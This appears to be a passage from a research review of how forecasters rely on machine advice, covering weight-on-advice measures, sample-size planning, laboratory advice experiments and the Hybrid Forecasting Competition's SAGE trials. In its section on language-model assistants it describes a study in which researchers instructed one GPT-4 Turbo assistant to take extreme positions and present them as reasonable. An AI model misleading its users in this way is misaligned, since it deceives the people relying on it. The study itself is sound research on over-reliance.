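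The full method uses the spread of the forecasts as well as the average. If everyone moves a quarter of the way toward the same number, the standard deviation of their forecasts shrinks to 0.75 of what it was. For each question and period, the researchers used maximum likelihood, which picks the value of α that makes the observed forecasts most probable. Each period lasted a week or a quarter of the time the question was open, whichever was longer, and they dropped periods with fewer than four forecasts in either group. They reduced questions with several answers to two figures, the probability on the correct answer and the probability on everything else, so they could estimate α for those questions only once the outcome was known.

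The paper's variance figures appear to contain an error. Abeliuk and colleagues say that seeing the machine forecast reduced the variance of people's forecasts, but they report a variance of 0.073 for those who saw it and 0.052 for the control group, which also contradicts their equation. If the labels were swapped, the ratio implies an α of about 0.84, close to the average of 0.86 that they estimated with the full method.

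The method assumes that the control group is comparable to the people who saw the machine forecast. Random assignment makes this plausible, but participants chose their own questions, so a visible machine forecast could attract different people to a question. The model also assumes that priors follow a normal distribution, although probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Finally, it assumes that the population is homogeneous. Abeliuk and colleagues relaxed this assumption by estimating separate priors for more and less skilled forecasters, using 126 other questions to distinguish the two groups.

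Within each of those groups, the model still assigns everyone the same α. Suppose the control group's standard deviation is 20 points. If everyone who sees the machine forecast moves a quarter of the way toward it, the standard deviation should fall to 15. If a quarter of them copy the forecast and the rest ignore it, the average is still 40%, but the standard deviation rises to about 24. A researcher who sees the average shift and the standard deviation rise should suspect that people are using different strategies and distrust the single α.

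When the control group's average is already close to the machine's forecast, the average will hardly move however much people rely on that forecast, and only the change in spread provides information about reliance. This was probably common in HFC because the control group could see the historical chart, and a person can extend a flat line by eye almost as well as a statistical model can.

A precise estimate of α does not show why it is high or low. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that high confidence in one's own prior and low trust in the model both push α toward 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses a decision rule for combining a prior belief with advice, in which the weight on each source depends only on how precise the person thinks it is relative to the other. Under this rule, an analyst who expects errors of about 10 points from themselves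 and 20 from the machine should use an α of 0.8, and so should an analyst who expects errors of 20 and 40. Their forecasts will show the same reliance, although the first analyst is confident and the second has a low opinion of the machine.

Analysts who misjudge their own accuracy might benefit from a record of their past scores, and those who misjudge the machine's accuracy might benefit from a record of its scores. Forecasts alone don't show which error an analyst is making, so researchers also need other data, such as each person's estimate of how far off they and the machine are likely to be.

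Some people may never have looked at the machine forecast. Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game with 69 participants, who in some rounds had to take an extra step to get advice from a personal AI. Some did not try, and others tried and failed. If half of a group never looks at the machine's number and the other half moves halfway toward it, the group's average α is 0.75. A manager might mistake that for mild distrust and rewrite the explanation of the model, when the problem was that the chart was hard to find.

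### Cases that break the formula

The weight on advice is undefined when the machine's forecast equals the person's first forecast, because the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually drop these cases. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, these cases made up 2.33% of answers. They may be more common when the answers are probabilities, since people favor round numbers such as 20% and 50%.

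Initial estimates that nearly match the machine forecast distort the results more than exact matches do, because they stay in the data. An analyst who starts at 68%, sees a machine forecast of 70% and rounds to 70% has a weight of 1. If the analyst has just read some bad news and enters 65% instead, the weight is −1.5. Neither weight is a good measure of reliance, but a handful like them can change an average considerably.

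People also sometimes move past the advice, which produces a weight above 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that this happened in about 6% of cases in earlier research and follows the common practice of setting such weights to 1. Logg and colleagues do the same and raise negative weights to 0. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* instead removed the roughly 3% of cases in which the final answer fell outside the range between the first answer and the advice. These choices can change the result. For example, raising negative weights to 0 makes a group that sometimes moves away from the machine's forecast look more receptive than it is.

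Some studies, including *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, calculate the weight by dividing the absolute size of the move by the absolute size of the gap. An analyst who starts at 30%, sees a machine forecast of 70% and drops to 20% then gets a weight of 0.25, the same as one who rises to 40%. The signed formula gives −0.25 for the drop, so it is the better choice for studying resistance to machines.

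*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* argues that a person has no reason to give advice a weight above 1. That is reasonable for its task, estimating flight distances between cities, but a weight above 1 can be justified when the estimates are probabilities. Suppose an analyst would give an event a 50% chance without evidence, reaches 60% after reading diplomatic cables, and learns that a machine reached 70% from unrelated economic data. Both sets of evidence point the same way, so together they justify more confidence than either does alone. If they are independent, Bayes' rule gives 78%. An analyst who enters 78% has a weight of 1.8 and has made no error, so cutting the weight to 1 would hide good reasoning.

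Regression avoids dividing by small gaps. The researcher fits one line through all the cases, with the person's move on one axis and the gap on the other, and takes the slope as the weight. Cases with zero gap can then be included, and cases with small gaps lose most of their influence. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) propose mixed-effects regression, which lets the weight vary from person to person and question to question.

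Large disagreements dominate an ordinary regression of this kind, in which a question with a 40-point gap counts 400 times as much as one with a 2-point gap. This is a problem if people treat near and distant advice differently, as they may. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* discusses earlier evidence that people ignored the opinions furthest from their own and averaged the rest. The average weight people give to advice therefore depends partly on which questions the researcher chose, and two studies can produce different estimates of reliance only because the machine's forecasts were further from people's initial ones in one of them.

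### How many questions are enough

In the ceasefire example, moving from 30% to 40% gains 0.26 if the event happens and loses 0.14 if it does not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs a number of similar questions equal to about 7.85 divided by the square of the standardized effect, which is the average gain divided by its standard deviation. If the events happen half the time, the average gain is 0.06, the standard deviation is 0.20, and the researcher needs about 90 questions. If they happen 40% of the time, exactly matching the analyst's final forecast, the average gain is only 0.02 and the researcher needs about 750 questions, which would take years to collect.

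HFC gives an idea of how large an effect a whole hybrid system can have. In the second trial, SAGE's best official method of combining forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the control group's best method. SAGE's developers report this difference as a Cohen's d, or standardized difference, of 0.126. By the formula above, detecting a difference of this size would take about 495 questions answered under both conditions. With the trial's 398 questions, the chance of detecting it would have been about 71%.

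That calculation is right only if 0.126 is the gap between the two methods divided by the standard deviation of the differences between their scores. Cohen's d more often uses the standard deviation of the scores themselves. Dividing the gap of 0.0333 by 0.126 gives a standard deviation of 0.26, which seems large for the differences between two methods that would have scored well or badly on many of the same questions. If 0.26 is instead the standard deviation of the scores, the number of questions needed depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is about 100 if the correlation is 0.9, about 495 if it is 0.5 and about 990 if it is zero. A researcher planning a new study should run a pilot to measure the standard deviation of the paired differences rather than borrow 0.126.

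Adding participants does not make up for having too few questions. If a thousand people answer the same 20 questions, a study can measure very precisely how far they moved toward the machine's forecasts, but whether the move improved their accuracy still depends on 20 outcomes. Repeated forecasts on one question are not separate tests either. The main regressions in Abeliuk and colleagues have 526 observations, but these are estimates for successive periods within a smaller set of questions.

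Separate questions can share a cause. If fighting closes the Strait of Hormuz, it may decide questions about the price of oil, attacks on tankers, the Iranian rial and inflation in India. A machine that extrapolates from calm months will miss all four, and analysts who ignored it will get credit on four questions for a single piece of judgment or luck. Suppose questions come in groups of five and the gains from following the machine have a correlation of 0.3 within each group. Then 495 questions carry as much information as 225 independent ones, and the researcher would need almost 1,100 to restore the planned 80% statistical power. Spreading the questions across regions and subjects helps. The researcher can also calculate the margin of error by resampling whole groups of related questions, which treats the crisis in the strait as one event.

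## Laboratory experiments with advice on geopolitical questions

Most experiments on advice ask people to guess weights, distances or dates. A handful use geopolitical questions, and one recruited people who work in national security. In nearly all of the geopolitical experiments, the advice came from human crowds, even when the researchers presented it as an algorithm's. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to the idea of a machine forecast than of how well they notice a machine's mistakes. In one later experiment, a language model gave the advice and made some very large mistakes, but the researchers did not record what participants thought before they consulted it.

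### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues first showed 202 members of the general public a photograph and asked them to guess the weight of the person in it. They then offered participants a second figure, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164). Participants who read that an algorithm had calculated this figure moved 45% of the way toward it on average, while those who read that it was the average guess of earlier participants moved 30%. Logg and colleagues call this difference "algorithm appreciation".

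Their fourth experiment tested whether professionals respond the same way. A government employee sent the survey to email lists on national security, and 70 people took part, most of them US government staff or contractors. For comparison, 301 workers on Mechanical Turk answered the same questions. Everyone guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events:

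- Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016.
- A North American country, the EU or an EU member state would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016.
- The United Kingdom would invoke Article 50, the treaty clause that starts a country's exit from the EU, before 1 July 2017.

Participants gave a first answer, saw the advice and could then revise. For the three forecasts, some read that the advice was an estimate from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of forecasters in a tournament. Both groups saw the same numbers, which came from people forecasting on Good Judgment Open. Logg and colleagues could honestly call the source an algorithm because averaging is a simple one, but no statistical model of sanctions or British politics produced the advice.

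Lay people gave more weight to the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave advice of either kind less weight than lay people did, by 0.60 standard deviations, and their average weight was below 0.30. The label also affected them less (p = 0.025 for the difference between the samples). These results combine the photograph task with the forecasts and cover the 282 lay people and 61 professionals who finished all four tasks. In both samples, people who felt sure they knew what an algorithm is gave less weight to advice, whatever its label.

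The professionals' resistance is hard to attribute to their expertise. Logg and colleagues asked participants how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day). The professionals averaged 3.73 and the lay people 2.29, which means many of the professionals can't have been making forecasts daily. The professionals were also older, and 67 of the 70 were men, while about half the lay sample were women. One group was offered a raffle for an iPad and the other a raffle for $10. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the samples probably differ in many ways besides expertise, though they cite an earlier study in which attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did.

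A later analysis complicates the claim that the label made little difference to professionals. In a conference poster, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, split advice taking into two stages. First, a person decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it outright or compromise. Only people who compromise reach the second stage, where they choose how far to move. The average weight on advice is then:

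average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight)

If six people in ten decline the advice, one adopts it and three move halfway towards it, the average weight on the advice is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one of the six decliners adopts it instead, the average rises to 0.35, although the three people who combine the advice with their own forecasts still move halfway.

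When Himmelstein and Budescu applied this model to the data from Logg and colleagues, algorithm appreciation appeared in the first stage but not in the second. Both professionals and lay participants were more likely to adopt advice outright when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Only about 35 professionals saw each label, so a few people could account for the result among professionals. Still, it suggests that professionals who dismiss most advice may sometimes adopt an algorithm's estimate outright, which would not be visible in a low average weight.

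### What ignoring the advice cost

Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals "hurt their accuracy" by relying less on algorithmic advice, but this conclusion rests on only three outcomes. The table gives the Brier score of the advice on each outcome and the score of a hypothetical forecaster who always answered 40%.

| | Advice | Outcome | Score of the advice | Score of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
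| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 cars | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Sanctions over a cyberattack | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 | 0.72 |
| UK invokes Article 50 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Anyone who copied all the advice scored 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 available to a person who knew nothing and entered 50% three times. The main reason was the sanctions question, where the forecast of 12% may have been sensible but the event happened two days before the deadline. If the sanctions had come on 1 January instead, copying the advice would have scored 0.18 on average and the forecaster who stayed at 40% would have scored 0.45, so refusing to move would have looked like a serious mistake.

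Given how the three questions resolved, a forecaster who began at 40% on all of them would have done worse by moving any distance toward the advice. One who began at 70% for Tesla, 30% for sanctions and 30% for Article 50 would have improved their score from 0.98 to 0.68 by copying it. Whether discounting the advice did harm therefore depends on each person's first forecasts. Logg and colleagues compared the groups' final scores rather than the change in each person's score from first forecast to last, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the groups' first forecasts.

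The gap is also less simple than the conclusion implies, because lay people scored better than professionals only when the advice carried the algorithm label. When it carried the human label, the two samples scored about the same. The test of whether the label affected the two samples' accuracy differently gave p = 0.042. This test accounts for chance variation in who took part, but not in which three questions they answered.

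There are better reasons to think the professionals relied on the advice too little. It pooled the views of many forecasters, and a crowd's average usually beats most of its members. In a separate experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had combined 314 people's estimates. By the researchers' benchmark, these participants should have fully adopted the combined estimate, but they moved only 34% of the way towards it. However, this task was also a visual guess, and no participant had special knowledge of the answer. A cyber specialist who knew how seriously officials were taking a particular intrusion might have been right to give a crowd of volunteers less weight. The researchers did not record what the professionals knew, so we can't tell whether those who resisted the advice had such knowledge or were merely stubborn.

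### Preferring an advisor and following one

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, tested whether such preferences matter in two IARPA-funded experiments on geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second experiment, they could also choose a hybrid of human and algorithmic advice, which they preferred on both subjects. Perhaps people would rely on machines more sensibly if researchers paid attention to the subjects on which people trust them.

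These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. People who said they would rather hear from humans about an election were no more persuaded by a forecast when it came from humans. Participants responded mainly to how far the advice was from their first forecast and how confident the advisor was relative to them.

In *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, a preregistered plan for a further experiment, Himmelstein (2022) reports that participants who received unsolicited advice revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have improved accuracy on average. Whatever its label, the advice was an aggregate of crowd judgments.

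The labels did not distinguish better sources from worse ones, so participants lost nothing by disregarding them, though they had no way of knowing that. They apparently believed that algorithms were worse than people at politics, yet they followed the algorithm on political questions as much as they followed people. The experiments show that a stated preference is a poor guide to behavior, but not whether people would learn to follow a machine selectively if its accuracy varied by subject.

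In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compare advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two, and vary whether participants see explicit information about accuracy. A researcher could adapt this design to geopolitical questions by showing participants separate track records for economics and politics and checking whether they rely more on the advice where the record is better.

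The effect of the distance between advice and a person's own answer also needs careful interpretation. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* reanalyzes an experiment by Schultze and colleagues in which people estimated distances between European capitals and tended to discount advice that was very close to their own answer or very far from it. When the advice was close, they mostly declined it. In forecasting, declining close advice makes almost no difference to accuracy. If the true chance of an event is 35%, an analyst who stays at 30% instead of adopting a machine forecast of 35% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.005. If the true chance and the machine forecast are both 60%, staying at 30% worsens it by 0.18, or 36 times as much. Two analysts who each decline half of the machine's forecasts may therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy, depending on whether they decline the forecasts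 close to their own or the ones far from them.

The 2023 finding that the source does not matter appears to conflict with the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found, but the two-stage model narrows the disagreement. When Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to their own data, they found some algorithm appreciation that their original analysis had missed. It occurred on questions with a long time horizon, again in the first decision about whether to use the advice at all. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues take the same approach to a wider set of advice experiments in their meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. They presented it at a symposium where another contribution reported appreciation of algorithmic and hybrid advice, with no aversion. An algorithm label probably has a small effect, usually in the machine's favor, which averaging can easily hide.

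### Asking for advice, and paying for it

In all the experiments described so far, participants received advice without requesting it. An analyst with a forecasting tool usually has to open it, find the right question and decide that the answer is worth the time. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), published in *Decision*, reports two geopolitical experiments that come closer to that situation. Participants made a forecast, chose an advisor and requested its advice before deciding whether to revise their forecast.

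When a hybrid advisor was available, people tended to choose it over a human or an algorithm alone. They then revised their forecasts in the same way whichever advisor they had chosen. This extends the earlier result, because people might have deferred more to an advisor they had selected themselves. In a registered plan for a very similar experiment, Himmelstein had predicted that offering hybrid advice would improve accuracy, but the published experiments showed no such benefit.

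Charging for advice made people more selective about requesting it, and their accuracy improved more when they did request it. According to Himmelstein, earlier work of the same kind charged participants by reducing the bonus they could earn for accuracy.

At least two explanations could account for the larger gains. People may have requested advice mainly on questions where they felt lost and almost any sensible advice would help. Or they may have taken the advice more seriously because they had paid for it. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which paying for advice increased its use. If the gains came from choosing the right questions, an agency could teach analysts when to consult the machine. A free tool would not produce the same gains if they came from the payment.

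A larger gain per request also does not necessarily mean better forecasts overall. If people with free advice request it on 80 questions out of 100 and improve their Brier score by 0.05 each time, the total improvement is 4 points. If a charge cuts the requests to 30 and doubles the improvement to 0.10, the total is only 3 points. A manager who looked only at the cases where analysts consulted the machine would conclude that the charge had worked. To judge reliance fairly, a researcher has to score all the questions, including those on which people did not request advice.

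### Conversations with a language model

Besides giving a probability, a language model can explain its reasoning, supply a historical statistic or criticize a user's draft forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether such help improves forecasts. They recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and analyzed the forecasts of the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assistant at least once.

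On 21 November 2023, participants answered six questions that would resolve at the end of December, giving estimates of quantities rather than probabilities. Two questions were at least partly geopolitical, one about refugees and migrants arriving in Europe by sea and the other about the ruble's exchange rate. The others concerned a stock index, Bitcoin's computing power (its "hash rate"), commercial flights and the number of new AI papers.

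The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, without internet access. The researchers instructed one of these to reason like a superforecaster, starting from past cases and stating its uncertainty. They instructed the other to ignore past cases, take extreme positions and present these as reasonable. The control group's assistant was a much weaker model instructed to give no forecasts.

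The table shows how far off the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants were when the researchers asked them directly, and the average error of the people who used each assistant. Participants' errors are in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

| | Sound assistant alone | Biased assistant alone | Control group | People with sound assistant | People with biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
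| Stock index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Arrivals by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Over all six questions, the average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the sound assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistant groups was not statistically significant. The biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question, yet the people who used it had the lowest errors on three of the six.

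Schoenegger and colleagues trace much of this to the Bitcoin question. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars and entered figures that were far too low. The biased assistant led people to enter much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the sound assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. The researchers decided to drop the question after seeing the data, so this version of the result needs to be replicated.

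People did better with an assistant designed to mislead them than with one that gave no forecasts. This is probably because participants could enter any number. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so even a figure that is 46% too high would greatly improve their answer. Schoenegger and colleagues capped extreme errors and note that most of the biased assistant's advantage came from fewer answers at the cap. An analyst who works on Mediterranean migration already knows roughly how many people arrive in a month, so a bad assistant would help them much less and could do more harm.

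The medians, which a few wild guesses hardly affect, support this explanation. With the Bitcoin question removed, the median error, averaged across the other five questions, was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the sound assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. So the biased assistant kept some people from giving absurd answers but apparently pulled typical participants away from reasonable ones. This is the study's best evidence of over-reliance, though it too comes from an exploratory analysis, and the average improvement of 29% obscures it.

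The experiment as a whole measures improvement, not reliance. Participants could consult the assistant from the start, and the researchers did not ask for a forecast beforehand, so nobody can calculate a weight on advice. The method that Abeliuk and colleagues used for HFC, which uses the control group's forecasts as a stand-in for people's prior beliefs, would be hard to apply here because it requires everyone to see the same machine forecast. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user asks and varies at random even between users who ask the same thing. A researcher would need the transcript of each conversation to know what advice the person received.

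The comparison also leaves out people working alone. The control group had a chatbot too, which kept effort similar across conditions, so the 24% improvement is relative to a weak assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues say they can't rule out a harmful effect compared with having no assistant, though they think it unlikely.

The assistants helped skilled and less skilled forecasters about equally, which the researchers had not expected. However, the researchers measured skill with a few short warm-up questions and drew the whole sample from the general public, so the result provides little basis for predicting how much the assistants would help specialists.

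A better design for studying reliance would ask participants for a forecast before the chat begins and record every number the chatbot gives. The chatbot would be accurate on some questions and inaccurate on others, since people can only show good judgment about advice when its quality varies. A separate group would give no first forecast, to test whether committing to a number changes how people use the chatbot.

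### Where a single session falls short

Across these experiments, advice from a crowd or a model is usually useful, but people often don't use it. When they can see their own first forecast, many don't change it at all. What people say about algorithms also only weakly predicts how they use an algorithm's forecast. In the study by Logg and colleagues, professionals gave the machine's advice little weight on average, but some may still have adopted its figure outright.

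The participants in the experiment by Logg and colleagues, however, never saw the machine fail, because everyone had finished before the United States announced its cyber sanctions or Britain invoked Article 50. An analyst who used the same source for a year would remember the 12%. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people who had seen an algorithm err became less willing to choose it, even over a less accurate human forecaster. Reliance measured before any feedback could therefore be much higher than reliance six months later.

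Feedback may not always work in that direction. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, describe conflicting findings from earlier studies. Feedback moved people's preference from algorithms to human judgment when they predicted an outcome from a set of cues, but had the opposite effect when they extended a time series. Harvey and De Baets suspected that the studies' methods explained the difference, because the cue studies had asked people to choose between forecasts and the time-series studies had measured how they took advice. The question is open for geopolitics, where many machine forecasts are extended time series.

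Longer studies are possible outside the laboratory. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed 401 people who made financial predictions over 18 days, and tracked how the source and accuracy of advice affected its use over time. People tended to use algorithmic advice less when it was inaccurate, which suggests that they noticed the errors. Financial predictions give quick feedback, though, whereas an analyst may wait months to learn whether a machine forecast about a treaty was right.

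The stakes were also very low. Participants could win $10, an iPad or a $100 prize, and nobody had to defend a forecast to a supervisor. Accountability could increase or decrease reliance, and these experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. Analysts might follow the machine because they may have to explain themselves if they override it and are wrong, or they might disregard it because they don't want to risk their reputations on a number whose origins are obscure.

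Participants in these experiments, except perhaps some of the national security professionals, also had little information that the advisor lacked. Much of an analyst's value comes from reports that are not available to a public forecasting model, and the hardest part of using the model is deciding whether those reports justify departing from its forecast. To study that decision, researchers would have to give participants real evidence that the model lacks, ask many more than three or six questions, and let participants revise their forecasts as news arrives.

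## What the Hybrid Forecasting Competition trials found

Most of the laboratory experiments took one session and asked a handful of questions. In HFC, people forecast for months on many more questions and could see how accurate the machine's forecasts turned out to be. The published findings on reliance come from trials of one contractor's system, SAGE, in 2018 and 2019. The 2018 volunteers gave the machine forecast a weight of about 0.14, which was defensible because they forecast better than the machine did. In 2019 the machine forecast better than the average paid participant, who should have given it much more weight than 0.14.

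### The 2019 trial

SAGE's developers randomly assigned 547 paid participants to three versions of the website. The charts group (190 people) saw historical data and news articles. The models group (158) saw the same material plus the ARIMA forecast, which projects a series from its recent values, changes and errors. The adjustable-models group (199) could also switch to another model, change the span of past data, or set the forecast's average and spread by hand. Benjamin says the adjustable version followed up earlier experiments, in which people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could alter it.

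IARPA's test team ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool on a separate platform, with no charts or machine forecasts. Any difference between SAGE's participants and the controls could therefore come from the platform. The comparison between the models group and the charts group best isolates the effect of a machine forecast, because their pages were otherwise the same. But it covers only the 177 questions with charts and ARIMA forecasts, under half of the questions in the trial.

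### Where SAGE's advantage came from

SAGE's best official score was 0.3065, 9.8% better than the control group's 0.3398. This is in line with the 10% gain over a human-only baseline that IARPA lists among the program's accomplishments. According to Benjamin's breakdown, the machine forecasts directly accounted for only a small part of the gain.

| Step | Share of the advantage so far |
|---|---|
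| Apply SAGE's formula for combining people's forecasts to the control group | 31% |
| Add the forecasts of SAGE's own participants | 97% |
| Add the machine forecasts | 100% |

The formula differed from other methods mainly by pushing the crowd's average less far toward 0% or 100%, especially in the early months.

The middle step, which accounts for about two-thirds of the advantage, is hard to interpret. SAGE's best method used the control group's forecasts as well as those of its own participants, so it drew on 1,085 people, while the control method drew on 538. The breakdown can't separate any effect of having twice as many people from any effect of the machine forecasts, which 357 of the added participants could see and may have moved toward.

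A narrower analysis looked only at the questions for which SAGE had its strongest model. On these, crowds who could see machine forecasts had Brier scores 6% better than crowds who couldn't, so a crowd that would have scored 0.30 would score about 0.28. Adding the machine forecast again when combining everyone's answers improved the score by another 2 or 3 percentage points. None of these gains was individually statistically significant. For comparison, a system that recommended questions to people based on their record and interests improved scores by up to 7%.

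In *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) found a gain of similar size with a neural network that learned how to weight each forecast. On questions with both kinds of forecast, the network scored 0.297 using people alone, 0.318 using machines alone and 0.290 using both. When the researchers removed the labels showing who had made each forecast, the network could no longer connect a forecast to its source's record, and it scored 0.303 with or without the machine forecasts.

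Machine forecasts were more valuable when fewer people were forecasting. Benjamin's team deleted the forecasts of randomly chosen participants to imitate a platform with more questions than its users could cover. The crowd's accuracy fell as the team removed more people, but it fell less when the combined forecast included machine forecasts. SAGE's best method gave a time-series model the same weight as eight people of average skill, so the model supplies most of the final forecast when three people have answered a question but has little effect when a hundred have.

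HRL and Raytheon BBN, the other two contractors, do not appear to have published comparable results. HRL (2017) announced a system called MATRICS, which would use incentives to keep participants engaged. USC Viterbi, the engineering school that houses SAGE's team, described its own institute and Raytheon BBN as the finalists. It reported that SAGE beat two competing systems in 2019 but did not give their scores. One of the two may have been the control platform. Raytheon BBN's results would be useful because Intelligence Community News' *IARPA selects Raytheon for predictive analytics competition* describes plans to show forecasters the machine's reasoning as well as its results. SAGE's participants saw a line on a chart with a shaded band around it, which gave them little basis for judging whether the model had missed something.

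### Who gained from seeing a forecast

A crowd's forecasts can improve even when most of its members' forecasts don't. To compare individuals, Benjamin expressed each score in standard deviations from the average for the same question on the same day, so that people wouldn't look worse for choosing hard questions. Lower scores are better, so the best quarter falls below the 25th percentile.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
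|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Models | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The typical control participant, who had neither a chart nor a machine forecast, did slightly better than the typical SAGE participant. Within SAGE, the models group beat the charts group by 0.012 at the mean, 0.042 at the median and 0.065 at the 25th percentile. The gap at the 25th percentile was larger when only questions with charts were counted, where skilled people who saw a model scored −0.618 and skilled controls scored −0.545. Benjamin concludes that machine forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones.

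These figures could also reflect some people copying the machine forecast regardless of their skill. They would do very well when it was right and very badly when it was wrong, so the best quarter of scores would improve, the worst quarter would decline and the mean would barely move. The results roughly fit this pattern, and the models group's scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.143 against 0.987 for the charts group. The measure of skill appears to be the score itself, which can't distinguish a skilled forecaster from a lucky copier. A stronger test would identify the skilled people beforehand, using different questions.

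Adjustable models made little difference, because participants rarely touched the controls. The adjustable-models group had the best mean of SAGE's three groups, but it did not do well on questions with charts, the ones with something to adjust. Its lead must therefore have come from questions for which it had no model. This makes the trial weak evidence about whether control over a model helps people use it better, but it does show that an agency can't count on busy people to use such controls.

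### Half an hour of training

SAGE's developers also randomly assigned some participants to about 30 minutes of training in their second active week. The training used a cartoon story to teach general probabilistic reasoning, briefly explain how each model worked, and discuss the dangers of trusting a model too much or too little. The comparison group read popular articles about forecasting without practical tips. The two groups had been similar before the training, but afterwards the trained participants were more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations. An animated version worked better than a static one.

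The training effect looks like the largest in the trial, but it is not directly comparable with the others because the gap of 0.56 is probably measured against the spread of people's average scores, which is much narrower than the spread of single forecasts. It is also unclear whether training improved reliance. A person who learns to start from historical frequencies will forecast better on every question, including the 221 with no chart or ARIMA forecast. To test whether the advice about models helped, a researcher would have to compare the full course with one that omitted that advice, and check whether trained people moved toward the machine more often when it was right.

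### Volunteers who mostly kept their own view

Abeliuk and colleagues applied their method to SAGE users who saw the machine forecast, with a chart-only group for comparison. Their data almost certainly come from the 2018 trial, since the participants were unpaid volunteers and the paper's example question concerns the exchange rate of the South Korean won on 29 June 2018. However, they say the study lasted about seven months, while the trial ran for six. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) gives the trial's dates as 7 March to 7 September. Beger and Ward built the time-series models that SAGE used.

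On average, the volunteers gave their own prior view a weight (α) of 0.86 and the machine forecast a weight of 0.14. Someone who would have said 30% and saw a machine forecast of 70% moved to about 36%. In other studies of advice, people typically move more than a third of the way toward the advice. The volunteers had less reason to move because they could already see the chart that the model was extrapolating, so the forecast gave them little new information.

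To see what changed the weight, Abeliuk and colleagues ran regressions on α. Their split into a more skilled and a less skilled half rested on separate questions, which is the precaution missing from the 2019 comparison. They also recorded whether the machine forecast confirmed the group's view, in a particular sense. If the group leans toward "yes" at 70%, a machine forecast of 80% confirms its view and one of 60% does not, although both favor "yes". With everything else at its average, the regression implies these weights on the machine:

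| | Forecast does not confirm the group's view | Forecast confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled half | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Less skilled half | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Agreement thus doubled the weight that less skilled people gave the machine. Abeliuk and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it may be, since the model's and the volunteers' forecasts were based on the same chart and the model's agreement added little evidence. But they define the group's view as the average forecast of people who had already seen the machine's number, so reliance on the machine affects the variable that is supposed to explain it.

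More skilled volunteers also seemed better at telling when the machine was worth following. Abeliuk and colleagues measured the machine's helpfulness on a question by the share of the chart-only group it outscored. When helpfulness rose by one standard deviation, skilled people raised their weight on the machine by 0.046, from about 0.15 to 0.20. Less skilled people raised theirs by 0.015, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the halves is also uncertain, because one this large would turn up by chance about 9% of the time if the two estimates are independent.

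People also gave the machine's forecasts slightly less weight after its forecasts on earlier questions had scored badly, about 0.02 less for a fall of one standard deviation in their performance. Laboratory studies of algorithm aversion might lead one to expect a stronger reaction. All the factors together explained only about a sixth of the variation in α.

Several statements in the paper conflict with its own figures:

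- The regression shows people giving the machine slightly less weight on difficult questions, and the results section reports it that way. The discussion then describes people as using the machine's advice when the task is difficult.
- The weight on the machine rose as its forecast got further from people's prior view. The introduction describes the opposite pattern as consistent with the findings.
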